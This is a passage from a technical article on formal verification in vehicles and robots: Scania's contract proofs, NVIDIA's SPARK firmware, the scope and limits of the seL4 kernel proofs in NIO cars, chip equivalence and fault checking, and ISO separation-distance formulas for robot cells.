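Loops also need an annotation called a loop invariant, a fact that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. For example, if a routine adds up ten readings, each between 0 and 100, a suitable invariant is "after *i* passes, the total is between 0 and 100 × *i*". The tool can use this to prove that the total is at most 1,000 after ten passes.

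The lamp requirement spans three seconds, but a contract covers only one call, so engineers can add a ghost variable, which exists only for the proof. Let *run* be the number of low readings in a row so far. The engineer adds the guarantee "counter is at least *run*, or counter is 300". Each call preserves this guarantee, because a low reading raises both numbers by one until the counter reaches 300, and a normal reading resets *run* to 0, while the counter is never negative. After 300 low readings in a row, the counter must therefore be 300, and by G2 the lamp is on.

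None of this is hard for six lines of code. At Scania, the difficulties came from the rest of the software.

### Scania's first three modules

Nyberg and colleagues describe three C modules on which Scania tried deductive verification, mainly with a verifier called VCC.

The first was the steering module that Scania also used in its trials of formal requirements. The team counted 27 requirements here instead of 32. Only 14 were suitable, meaning that they concerned this module alone and defined its outputs in terms of its inputs. The team proved 10 of these and ran out of time for the other four. It also found a possible contradiction between two of the requirements.

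VCC needed less than three minutes to check the finished module, but preparing the module for verification was slow. The requirements became the contract for the module's entry-point function, and the engineers then had to work out what each of the other nine functions had to do to fulfill it. Many requirements also referred to intermediate quantities that might not exist anywhere in the code.

The team tried to avoid writing contracts for the helper functions by inlining them, which means inserting a helper's code wherever another function calls it. After they inlined just a few, some runs did not finish within hours.

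The second module calculates how much torque a truck loses between the engine and the wheels. The engineers wanted to prove one safety-critical property, that the sum of several losses stays within a given interval, but never managed to. The module used floating-point numbers, the usual way of storing fractions, and VCC did not support reasoning about them. The module also had loops, which the steering module did not. A better tool would have solved only part of the problem, because the specification was mostly a flow chart that did not describe the intended behaviour or the interface precisely enough.

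The team also tried Frama-C, a verifier that does support floating-point numbers. But VCC handled complex data structures and concurrent tasks better, so neither tool suited all of Scania's code.

The third module, much smaller in scope, is a run-time monitor that checks a safety-critical output of another module to guard against a clutch engaging when it shouldn't. It has only one requirement, but that requirement involves time and depends on earlier events. Nyberg and colleagues report no completed proof for it, but they considered such monitors a possible way forward. If a monitor reliably blocks every dangerous output, engineers can prove the monitor correct and leave the complicated module behind it unproved. A monitor might also be small enough to inline, so engineers wouldn't have to write the helper contracts.

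The trials produced a prototype, Annotation Weaver, that automatically inserts some of the routine annotations, such as those stating that two pointers refer to separate parts of memory. Even with this help and several years of experience, the team found complex code laborious to verify. They also warned that engineers need to understand the theory behind the tool, because otherwise they may write a contract that describes a bug, and the tool will then prove that the buggy code satisfies the contract.

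### Two truck modules in 2026

Amilon and colleagues returned to Scania's code with Frama-C and had more success. They chose two small modules that run every 10 milliseconds. One is the original version of the steering-fluid routine. The other controls two magnetic valves in an electric truck's gearbox and must block them when the engine is at risk of overspeeding.

The team wrote contracts based on Scania's requirements and checked the latest available version of the code. For the steering-fluid module, the tool generated 80 proof obligations, including those for run-time errors, and proved them all in 8.4 seconds. For the gearbox module, it proved all 86 in 14.8 seconds, on a laptop.

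The specification was much longer than the program. The steering-fluid module has 88 lines of C, and its specification has 271:

| Part of the specification | Lines |
|---|---|
| Contracts for the module's own two functions | 127 |
| Contracts for functions in other modules that it calls | 109 |
| List of what the module may call, and in what order | 35 |

The second row is long because the module keeps its timer in a database that it shares with the rest of the control unit. To prove anything about the timer, the team had to describe how the database behaves, which they did with ghost variables. The two modules used different versions of the database, so the team had to adapt this description for the second module. The proofs don't show that the real database behaves as described.

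Each module took a verification engineer about two weeks, even though the team could reuse some contracts from earlier work. Nearly all of that time went into the contracts that specify what the code does. The requirements for the steering-fluid module were so poor that the team had to read the existing code to resolve ambiguities, as their predecessors had done eight years earlier.

The last row of the table concerns a gap in ordinary contracts. A module can satisfy its contract and still call a function it shouldn't, if the contract doesn't mention anything the call affects. Amilon and colleagues therefore wrote VerNFR, a checker that compares a module's calls with a list of permitted ones and looks for variables that the module reads before setting them. Writing the list took about a day per module, and VerNFR found no violations in Scania's code. It can't yet check the order of the calls.

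The researchers' toolchain nevertheless classed both modules as "not verified", because a separate tool reported breaches of the MISRA coding guidelines. In the steering-fluid module, all the reported breaches were in included files. Amilon and colleagues think the reports reflect Scania's own adaptations of the guidelines and don't indicate unsafe behaviour.

These much better results are not directly comparable with the earlier 10 out of 27, because the 80 and 86 obligations came from contracts the team had already managed to write, while many of the 27 requirements were unsuitable for the method. The newer modules are also simple, and Scania's application code has no recursion or unbounded loops.

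This was still a trial. Mattias Nyberg led the earlier account and co-wrote the new one, so the work at Scania may depend heavily on a few committed people.

### Code written by language models

A proof doesn't depend on who wrote the code. Amilon and colleagues treat every implementation as untrusted, whether it comes from a subcontractor, a junior engineer or a language model, and trust only the specification and the checking tools. This could suit generated code well, because a model can produce a new version in minutes and a tool can check it without anyone reading it first.

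They tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. The prompts contained Scania's requirements in ordinary language, the type definitions, and the header files, which declare the functions a module can use. Four of the six published runs also included the list of permitted calls. The verifier had up to ten minutes for each proof.

| Module | Model | List of permitted calls | Lines of C | Contract proved | MISRA check |
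|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 93 | yes | passed |
| Gearbox | Sonnet 4.6 | no | 94 | yes | passed |
| Gearbox | GPT-4o | yes | 37 | yes | failed |
| Steering fluid | Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 179 | timed out | failed |
| Steering fluid | Sonnet 4.6 | no | 183 | timed out | failed |
| Steering fluid | GPT-4o | yes | 83 | timed out | failed |

All six programs compiled and passed the VerNFR checks. Sonnet's gearbox code passed every check, which Scania's own version had not.

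The steering-fluid code may have been correct despite the timeouts. The verifier may have lacked necessary input, such as contracts for helper functions, which the programmer or model is supposed to supply. Sonnet's programs were about twice as long as the handwritten one, which may have made the proof harder, but GPT-4o's was slightly shorter and timed out too.

Six runs are far too few to estimate how often either model succeeds. The researchers chose them as representative of a larger set, and each combination of model, module and prompt has only one run. They also don't show whether the list of permitted calls helps. Sonnet did equally well without it, perhaps because the function names in the header files made each function's purpose obvious. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the three timeouts are poor evidence of what language models can do now.

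The experiment also left the slowest part of the work, writing the contracts, to people. The team had already written them, with existing code to consult when the requirements were unclear, but a new module would have no such code. An engineer who misread a vague requirement while writing the contract would get a proof of the wrong behaviour, whereas the proof might catch the same mistake by a model.

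Other tools may automate some of the remaining work. Some of the same researchers have built AutoDeduct, which infers the contracts of helper functions. Others have sent error messages from the compiler and verifier back to a language model so it can correct its code.

### NVIDIA replaces some of its C

Scania tried to prove properties of existing C code, while NVIDIA switched to another programming language, SPARK. SPARK is a subset of Ada, a language designed for reliable software, and leaves out features that make proof difficult. Programmers write contracts as part of the program, and a tool called GNATprove checks the code against them.

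Most of what outsiders know about how NVIDIA began using SPARK comes from AdaCore, which sells the tools. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* quotes several NVIDIA engineers and managers, but it is marketing material, so its account of which components use SPARK deserves more trust than its claims about savings.

According to AdaCore, NVIDIA ran a trial of SPARK on two applications in the last quarter of 2018. One checks the code that runs on several security processors, and the other changes the size of protected memory regions. In three months, a small team converted nearly all of the code from C to SPARK. Five developers had training in SPARK at the end of the trial, and more than 50 had it by the second quarter of 2022.

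NVIDIA began using SPARK on selected firmware, the low-level software built into its devices, in 2019. AdaCore lists the following uses:

- checks that the firmware of a graphics processor is authentic and unaltered;
- parts of the boot ROM, the first code that runs when a chip starts;
- firmware for a secure monitor;
- parts of an operating-system kernel that keeps programs isolated from each other.

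Many NVIDIA products were shipping with SPARK components by the time of the case study. However, most of these components handle security in graphics processors, not car safety.

NVIDIA's teams also don't prove everything about these components. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* describes five levels of assurance, from stone to platinum, and each project can choose its level. Projects at silver aim to prove the absence of run-time errors. Gold adds selected properties of what the program does, and platinum covers all its functional requirements. NVIDIA mostly wanted to prove the absence of run-time errors, with proofs of full behaviour in some cases.

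The NVIDIA staff AdaCore quotes are enthusiastic but mention difficulties. Cameron Buschardt, a software engineer, called his first attempts to prove non-trivial algorithms "disastrous". James Xu, a manager, had expected development in SPARK to take twice as long as in C, but he found the delay minor as long as the team applied SPARK to small, well-isolated areas.

Other claims are harder to assess. AdaCore reports that the gains in security and verification offset the cost of training and experimentation, but gives no figures for either. Buschardt saw no loss of speed when he compared new SPARK modules with equivalent C modules, which is plausible because the compiled code was almost identical. Xu estimates that about 70% of common security vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK, but doesn't show the calculation.

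### Proof and tests in the same unit

NVIDIA later adopted SPARK for DriveOS, its operating system for vehicles. AdaCore's *Investing in SPARK* says NVIDIA did so to reach the highest level of ISO 26262 assurance quickly and efficiently, though this is again the vendor's account. In 2025 the two companies published a detailed process for developing such software, and anyone can use it for free.

The process is more direct evidence of how engineers can combine proof with ordinary work, but NVIDIA's *Introduction* to it warns that the process doesn't represent the company's current internal one. TÜV SÜD reviewed the first version but didn't endorse it.

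The process applies to software units written entirely in Ada, and NVIDIA expects firms to use it for only some of their units. Engineers can prove a whole unit, test a whole unit, or prove some functions and test the others, and they don't have to decide in advance. NVIDIA's *Unit Design* notes that some proofs may take more time than the team has, in which case the team verifies those properties by other means.

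NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation* explains what to do when GNATprove can't complete a proof. Engineers first try to help the tool by giving it more time, adding a loop invariant or an intermediate fact, or splitting a complicated function into simpler ones. They can also change the function's contract to require more of its callers or guarantee them less, as long as the callers can still work with the new contract.

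If that doesn't work, and the tool hasn't found a case in which the code is actually wrong, they have several ways to go on without a full proof:

- tell the tool to assume the fact it can't prove, and explain in writing why it is true;
- dismiss a particular warning, also with an explanation;
- add code that checks the condition while the program is running;
- switch off proof for the whole function.

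In the steering example, an engineer might tell the tool to assume that the counter never exceeds 300. Someone other than the author must then review the explanation, and by default the program checks the assumption whenever the team runs its tests. If the engineer switches off proof for the whole function, the process requires a review, run-time checks and tests instead.

Engineers who avoid these shortcuts can do less testing. NVIDIA's *Terminology* defines a "cleanliness-adjusted ASIL", which determines how thorough the remaining tests must be. Suppose a team has proved all the ASIL D requirements of an ASIL D unit, and the only requirements left in ordinary language are ASIL B. If the unit contains no shortcuts, its tests have to meet only the ASIL B standard, which means running every statement and both outcomes of every decision. If the unit contains even one unproved assumption, its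 tests must meet the ASIL D standard, which also requires showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

This rule gives engineers a practical benefit for proving code, whereas ISO 26262 only recommends formal verification at ASIL C and D. Whether the benefit justifies the effort depends on the code. The process doesn't cover software architecture, concurrent tasks or the conversion of existing C code. Floating-point arithmetic, which the tool couldn't handle in Scania's torque module, needs a written justification, and NVIDIA's *Unit Verification* requires a reviewer to approve that justification.

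### Why proof of selected parts lasts

Several years after the trial, NVIDIA's engineers were still using SPARK. They had trained ten times as many developers and extended its use to vehicle software. No carmaker or supplier discussed here has maintained contract proofs for all of a control unit's software, and cost is probably the main reason. At Scania's rate of two weeks for 88 lines, the two-million-line control system that Bosch analysed would take one engineer roughly a thousand years. The real figure would be lower, since engineers would reuse contracts and work faster with practice, but it would have to be enormously lower before a firm would consider doing the work.

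The benefit of proving a piece of code depends on the harm a fault in it could cause, not just on its length. A fault in a chip's boot ROM can compromise everything that runs afterwards and is expensive to correct once the chip is in a customer's hands, while a fault in the code that displays the radio station is a nuisance. A firm that proves its most critical few thousand lines may therefore get much of the benefit for a small part of the cost.

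Selecting parts also lets engineers avoid proving code that the tools handle badly. Frama-C could verify the steering-fluid module, but VCC could not verify the torque module. A team committed to proving a whole program would have to find a way to prove a module like that, while a team that proves selected parts can test it or put a proved monitor behind it.

A failed proof is also less damaging under NVIDIA's process. Engineers who can't prove a function before a deadline go back to reviews and tests, which they know how to do, and keep the proofs they have. If the safety argument for a release depended on a complete proof, one unproved function could delay the product and give managers a good reason to drop the technique.

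Finally, a firm can start without replacing its existing code. Programmers can link SPARK code with C, so NVIDIA could convert one component at a time. Maintenance is manageable too, because when a function changes, the tool has to prove only that function again, unless its contract has also changed, in which case it has to repeat the proofs of the callers. That matters at a company like Scania, which changes some of its production software every week.

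Choosing small parts isn't enough, because Scania also worked on selected modules and its work has remained a trial. The companies differed in other ways, any of which could explain why the technique took hold at NVIDIA but not at Scania. NVIDIA had customers who examined its security closely, a vendor that answered questions quickly and, in many cases, new code to write, while Scania had old code, vague requirements and researchers who were often students. A comment in eeNews Europe's *Nvidia drives Ada and SPARK into driverless cars* suggests that the free process might help other car firms follow NVIDIA, but the publication of the process doesn't show that any of them has.

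Partial proof also has a weak point where proved and unproved code meet. GNATprove checks that SPARK code meets the assumptions of every function it calls, but it can't check a call from C. If C code sets the steering-fluid counter to 5,000 before calling the proved routine, the contract no longer guarantees anything about the routine's behavior. C code with a faulty pointer could also overwrite the counter at any moment. Engineers have to protect these boundaries in other ways, such as checking values as they arrive or using hardware that keeps one program out of another's memory.

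## Verified operating-system kernels and formally checked chips

A carmaker can use a component that someone else has already proved correct, which spreads the cost of the proof across every product that contains the component. The best-known example in software is seL4, an operating-system kernel that the Chinese carmaker NIO has used in mass-produced cars since 2024. Chip makers have relied on proof for longer, and carmakers benefit when they buy a processor.

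### What the seL4 proofs cover

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Among other things, it decides which memory each program can use. If the steering-fluid routine runs on the same processor as a music player, the kernel has to stop the music player from overwriting the counter. A faulty kernel might let a bug in the music player change the counter, and the proof of the steering-fluid routine would then no longer protect the driver.

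Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, far too many to prove correct. seL4 has only about 10,000 to 12,000, because it leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to separate programs. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, explains in the overview *seL4* that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

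The central proof, which the team completed in July 2009, shows that the C code does only what its specification allows. The specification describes the effect of each kernel operation, such as withdrawing a program's access to a page of memory, but not how the code achieves it. For each operation, the proof shows that if the kernel's data match the specification's model of the system beforehand, they still match afterwards and the specification permits the change. A kernel that starts in a matching state therefore stays in one.

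Code can meet a specification that is itself unsafe, so the team also proved that, under the specification, a program can't change another program's data, learn its secrets or take away its resources without authorisation. seL4 grants authorisation through capabilities, tokens that each let a program use one object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program. The carmaker's engineers still have to assign these carefully, because if they give the music player a capability to write to the page that holds the counter, seL4 will let it write there, as its specification requires.

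### When an assumption fails

The proofs rest on published assumptions about assembly code, boot code and caches. On Arm processors, seL4's proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct. They also assume that devices that write to memory without going through the processor, as network cards often do, won't overwrite the kernel. A faulty driver could cause this, so engineers have to verify these drivers or restrict the devices in some other way. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so one program might still learn something from how long another takes.

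The proofs of the seL4 kernel had assumed that cache operations worked properly, and in July 2026 this assumption turned out to be false. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a program with enough privileges could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped. The fault was in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors without virtualisation, including the versions with proofs. The proofs were still valid given their assumption about the cache.

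The next release, 17.0.0, came after an audit found faults in code that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of them. The published assumptions make such an audit easier because they show auditors where to look.

### Which versions have a proof

A proof applies to a particular configuration of the kernel on a particular family of processors. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the results announced in 2026 and the summary of compiler checks in Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*:

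| Configuration | C code meets specification | Programs isolated | Compiled code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes, since 2026 | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Intel | yes, except for a faster route for common calls | no | no |
| Real-time version, 64-bit RISC-V | yes, since 2026 | no | no |
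| Any processor, several cores | no | no | no |

The real-time version matters for cars because it can limit how much processor time each program gets. For example, engineers could allow a network driver 2 microseconds of every 10. The driver would then use at most 20% of the processor, however busy the network became, and the steering-fluid routine could still run every 10 milliseconds. The same proof for 64-bit Arm is still in progress.

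Engineers used to need a proof expert to adapt the seL4 kernel's proofs to a new circuit board, even within one processor family, because details such as memory addresses appeared throughout the proofs. When a project to fix this began, seL4 ran on 29 platforms but had proofs for only five. Gerwin Klein of the verification firm Proofcraft reports in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) that the share of Arm platforms with a proof rose from 13% to 90% in a year. The team also added a new platform without help from proof experts.

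### Who pays for the proof

The original proof of seL4's C code took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. The proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 8,500 lines of C. People wrote most of the steps by hand, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked them. The team verified about 17 lines of C per person per week, compared with 44 for the steering-fluid module at Scania, but seL4's code is much more complicated and the proof establishes much more about it.

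Eleven person-years is roughly 20,000 working hours. A firm that did this work for a single car model would spend 20 hours of expert time per car if it sold 1,000 cars, or 12 minutes per car if it sold 100,000. Heiser argues that the effort was no higher than for conventional high-assurance software, but that only a highly reusable component can justify it.

seL4's users don't have to pay even their share, because the code and the proofs have been open source since 2014. The kernel also runs in drones and in MEP's voice system for air traffic controllers. Keeping the proofs up to date does cost money, and they have grown to more than a million lines. Government defence and security agencies in the United States, Britain and Germany fund much of the current work. A carmaker that relies on seL4 therefore depends partly on those agencies to go on paying for proofs of the features it needs.

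The larger task for a carmaker is building the rest of the system on top of seL4. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it has no file system, networking or drivers of its own. Qu (2024), in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*, reports that NIO's team grew from two or three people in 2021 to about 40 by 2024. If the team averaged only 20 people over the last two years of that period, NIO put 40 person-years into its system, more than three times the effort of the original proof.

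### What NIO put into its cars

NIO's operating system, SkyOS, is a family of products for different parts of the car. SkyOS-M is built on seL4, and in 2023 NIO said the same of its hypervisor, SkyOS-H. Other members are not built on seL4, including SkyOS-L, a lightweight real-time system, and SkyOS-C, which is based on Android.

SkyOS is a family of systems, only one of which is based on seL4, so SkyOS deployment figures can easily lead readers to overestimate how many cars contain seL4. NIO had deployed SkyOS in more than 600,000 vehicles by October 2024, but it had been shipping the L, C and R members since 2022. The seL4-based system entered mass production only in September 2024, in the ONVO L60, so it can have been in only a small fraction of those cars. ChinaEVHome's *NIO's SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025) reports that SkyOS is installed in cars from all three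 of NIO's brands, but this also covers the whole family. Heiser reports that the seL4-based system has since spread to several updated models, but does not say how many cars have it.

In 2024, NIO used SkyOS-M only for body control, which typically means functions such as lights, doors and windows. NIO was still planning to extend it to other parts of the car and to get safety certification for its core services.

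NIO built its own operating system partly to gain control over the code. KrASIA's *Leaving our fate in the hands of suppliers is terrifying* describes a fault in a supplier's module that NIO's engineers could detect but not locate. Finding the cause took daily meetings with the supplier's European team, and NIO thought it could have fixed the problem in two days if the code had been its own. Any open-source kernel would have given NIO that control, though Qu also mentions seL4's formal verification as a reason for choosing it.

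Even with the kernel proof, NIO still had to test the rest of the system. Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy (2024), in *Bridging Academia and Industry*, report that more than 6,000 tests ran every night and that one important scenario failed 40% of the time at first. Of the about 3,000 defects found during development, only two were in the kernel, both in parts without a proof.

This is good evidence for seL4's quality, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The kernel is small and had been in use for years, while NIO's engineers had just written much of the code around it. Many of the 3,000 defects would probably have occurred on any kernel.

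### Is the kernel in the car a proved one?

The seL4 configuration that NIO ships probably doesn't have a complete proof. NIO's talks don't give the exact configuration, but one of the two kernel faults was in the lock that stops processor cores from interfering with each other, and the other was in the signals that cores send each other. NIO's engineers were therefore evidently running seL4 on several cores, and no multicore version has a complete proof. Their wish list in the same talk includes "a verified big-lock kernel".

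The single-core proof assumes that nothing else changes the kernel's data during an operation. With two cores, one could be withdrawing a program's access to a page while the other is passing that access on. A big lock prevents this by letting only one core into the kernel at a time. Someone would still have to prove that the lock works and protects everything the cores share. This proof matters because multicore seL4 has had bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash in another multicore configuration three months before NIO's talk.

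NIO may not get the proof it asked for, because seL4's developers have since chosen a different design, the multikernel. Each core runs its own copy of the kernel, so the kernels need no lock. That should let the developers reuse much of the single-core proof. The multikernel may also be faster. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes measurements suggesting that a big lock can make critical operations take around 50% longer.

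The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel proof for the third quarter of 2028. NIO's engineers also wanted a form of multikernel, but switching would take work because programs could no longer move between cores in the same way. Until then, NIO uses the kernel in production but apparently without its proof. The cars still benefit indirectly from the proofs of other versions, because the multicore version shares most of its code with them.

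NIO has meanwhile worked on limiting the damage from faults elsewhere. *Towards Dependable System Services* (Shen and Elkaduwe, 2025) discusses how to detect a failed service and restart it while the rest of the system keeps running. A driver is fairly easy to restart, but a file server is harder because it has to recover the information it kept about the programs that use it.

### Certified kernels and proved kernels

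Most carmakers buy a kernel with a safety certificate rather than a formally verified one. BlackBerry's QNX is in more than 275 million cars, according to one of the 2026 summit abstracts. It has no proof like seL4's, but its safety version is certified to ISO 26262 at ASIL D. AutoTechInsight's *Momenta and Xheart select QNX OS for Safety for autonomous driving platform* reports that the two companies recently chose that version for automated driving. A supplier can put the certificate directly into its safety case, whereas a firm that uses seL4 has to explain to an assessor what the proofs mean and still produce much of the usual evidence.

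A draft EU cybersecurity standard for operating systems had a similar problem. June Andronick of Proofcraft found that it didn't mention formal verification, so the makers of a proved kernel would have had to supply weaker evidence as well, such as a scan for memory errors. The committee has accepted Andronick's three proposals to add formal verification. This may not help carmakers much, since the EU regulates vehicles separately, but other manufacturers would have a new reason to choose a proved kernel.

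The shortage of ready-made software on top of seL4 may be easier to fix. LionsOS, an operating system designed for safety-critical devices, supplies drivers and networking in small, separate parts (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025). One of its network drivers has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware. Most parts are short enough for automatic provers to handle one at a time, and the developers expect to finish verifying the system in 2027. If they succeed, carmakers such as NIO, one of the project's sponsors, could reuse proofs of drivers and networking as well as of the kernel.

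In robotics, seL4 is still at the trial stage. A project for US Army ground vehicles has run ROS 2, the newer version of the ROS framework, on top of seL4 as a proof of concept. DornerWorks, an engineering firm, has adapted a small reconnaissance robot, which soldiers and police can throw into a building, to use seL4.

### Checking a chip before manufacture

Chip designers describe a circuit in a language similar to a programming language, and a tool turns the description into a network of logic gates. If the steering-fluid warning were built as a circuit, it would need nine bits to store the counter and one for the lamp. The bits would update together at each tick of a clock.

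Property checking is model checking applied to a circuit. The designer writes a property, such as "the counter never exceeds 300" or "two processor cores never access the same memory at once", and a tool tries to prove it or find a counterexample. The tool uses the same methods as software model checking, including bounded search and induction. Circuits suit these methods well because they have a fixed number of bits and follow the same rules at every clock tick. State explosion is still a problem for large designs, so engineers usually check one block at a time.

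Equivalence checking compares two versions of a circuit, typically the designer's description and the gates that a tool produced from it. The checker pairs up the bits that the two versions store. For each pair, a solver looks for inputs and stored values that would make the versions compute different next values. If there are none, and both versions start in the same state, they'll always behave identically, so the checker doesn't need to search through long sequences of states. The earlier version serves as the specification, as in comparisons of two software designs.

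The warning circuit shows how the two techniques help each other. The designer's version switches on the lamp when all nine bits of the counter match 300, which is 100101100 in binary. An optimised version could check only the four bits that are 1, since no smaller number has all four. But 301 has them too, so the checker reports a difference. Property checking can prove that the counter never reaches 301, and once the engineer gives the checker this fact, it no longer reports a difference.

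### Sorting random hardware faults

A correctly designed chip can still fail when a wire breaks or radiation flips a bit. Under ISO 26262, chip makers therefore estimate what share of a chip's failure rate comes from faults that could violate a safety goal without any safety mechanism catching them. The target is at most 1% for ASIL D and 3% for ASIL C.

Suppose the designer adds a second copy of the warning circuit and an alarm that goes off whenever the two lamp signals differ. Only the first copy controls the lamp. Engineers could then classify possible faults as follows:

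- A broken wire that leads only to a factory test connector is safe, because it can't affect the lamp.
- A counter bit stuck at 0 in the first copy could keep the lamp off, but the alarm detects the difference.
- A break in the wire between the first copy and the lamp is dangerous, because both copies still agree and the alarm stays silent.
- An alarm stuck at "off" is latent. It does no harm by itself, but it would hide a later fault.

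Engineers usually classify faults by simulating the chip with one fault at a time. If a fault has no visible effect, they can't tell whether it is harmless or the test inputs didn't reveal it. A formal tool can settle this by comparing a fault-free circuit with a faulty one. It first discards faults with no path to a safety-related output. For the others, it searches for inputs that change the output without setting off the alarm. If it proves no such inputs exist, the fault isn't dangerous on its own. Otherwise it produces an example for the engineers to examine.

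This can determine which ASIL target a chip meets. In an illustrative case, simulation leaves 3% of the failure rate unresolved, and the engineers cautiously count all of it as dangerous. The chip meets the target for ASIL C but not for ASIL D. If a formal tool then proves that faults making up 2.2 percentage points are harmless, 0.8% remains, and the chip meets the ASIL D target without a design change. The tool may run out of time on some faults, which engineers then have to simulate or go on counting as dangerous.

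### Why chip makers started earlier

Equivalence checking is now a standard step in digital chip design, and large chip makers commonly use property checking too. The cost of fixing faults is probably the main reason they took up proof before most software teams. A chip maker that discovers a fault after manufacture may need to pay for new production masks and wait months for new chips. In 1994, Intel found that its Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions, and replacing the chips cost the company about $475 million. Intel later became a prominent user of formal verification for arithmetic circuits.

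Chip verification is also easier to start. Equivalence checking needs no new specification, and chip makers can often reuse properties for standard connections between blocks, because many products follow the same rules. Software teams seldom have either advantage. Scania's engineers had to reconstruct what their code was meant to do before they could prove anything about it.

Software is also easy to change, which weakens the case for proving it correct before release. A carmaker that can send out a fix overnight may reasonably accept more faults than a chip maker can, at least in functions where a fault is only a nuisance. NVIDIA's boot ROM is an exception because it is as hard to correct as the chip itself.

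## Safety proofs for industrial robots

Formally verifying all the software that moves an industrial robot arm would be a huge task. Most robot cells avoid it by adding a second, much simpler controller that can stop the arm whatever the main controller is doing. Engineers then mainly need evidence that the stop works.

### Two controllers in one cell

A robot cell consists of the arm, its tools and workpieces, and the space around them. The motion controller plans the arm's path and coordinates its joints. The safety controller reads a few devices, such as a gate switch, an emergency stop button and a laser scanner that detects people, and determines whether the arm may move. The safety controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs in a short, repeating cycle.

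*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops when the person enters the protective field. If the two fields end 1 m and 2 m from the robot, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.5 m away.

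Engineers then have to show that the scanner detects anyone who enters the protective field, that the safety program always orders a stop when it does, and that the arm stops within a known time and distance. None of this involves the path planner. A firm can reprogram the arm for a new product, or let a neural network plan its movements, and the argument still holds as long as the arm doesn't become harder to stop. Scania's engineers considered a similar approach, verifying a small clutch monitor instead of the complicated module behind it.

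Formal verification applies most directly to the safety program. The scanner and the brakes are physical devices, so engineers have to measure how well they work.

The design also depends on the robot having a safe state it can reach quickly. An arm bolted to the floor can stand still, but a walking robot that cuts its motors may fall on someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that established methods can evaluate the sensors and safety PLC around a humanoid, but that the robot's own stopping mechanism is uncertified. The robot's stopping time depends on where it is in its stride and on its balancing software, so the safety argument must again include the complicated controller.

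### How far away a person has to be

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 on people working close to robots, contains a formula for the distance at which a robot has to start stopping. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as:

```
Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr
```

- Sh is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
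- Sr is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is how far part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the robot then travels 0.15 m in the 0.3 s it takes to stop. The last three terms add up to 0.2 m.

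```
Sh = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3)  = 0.64 m
Sr = 1.0 × 0.1          = 0.10 m
Ss                      = 0.15 m
C + Zd + Zr             = 0.20 m
Sp                      = 1.09 m
```

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance. Slowing the robot early still helps, because it then stops sooner and the person has less time to approach. At 0.5 m/s, with the same deceleration, the robot would stop in 0.15 s and the required distance would fall to about 0.69 m. If a slower sensor raised the system's reaction time to 0.2 s at the original speed, the distance would grow by 26 cm.

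The formula amounts to a short proof that the robot stops before anyone can touch it, provided no term is too small. But someone who runs at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 s before the robot stops, so a distance of 1.09 m would be too short. Bricher and Müller (2025) explain in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* that if a cell can't measure a person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s within half a metre of the robot. Engineers also have to use the worst-case reaction time, including delays from hardware faults, because an average would be too short about half the time.

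Engineers can shorten the distance by choosing more optimistic values. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 m/s because the working space is small. With that experiment's reaction and stopping times, this assumption shortens the distance by about 18 cm. It may be reasonable for someone standing at a bench, but engineers can't use the formula to check it.

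The formula is now part of the main robot safety standard. ISO (2025) incorporated most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2, the part on complete robot cells, and put the separation distance formula in Annex L. This annex is normative, so a firm that claims to follow the standard has to apply it wherever it relies on separation to protect people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition, which did not cover collaborative robotics.

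The new standard doesn't use the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be shown to be safe for collaboration. The same arm may be harmless when it carries a box of tissues and dangerous when it carries a hot metal bolt. A robot maker therefore can't complete the safety argument for its customers, however much it proves about the arm.

### Model checking the safety program

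The best-documented use of formal verification on safety PLCs is at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its access systems do much the same job as a robot cell's safety controller. They keep people out while the machine is running and stop it if someone opens a door.

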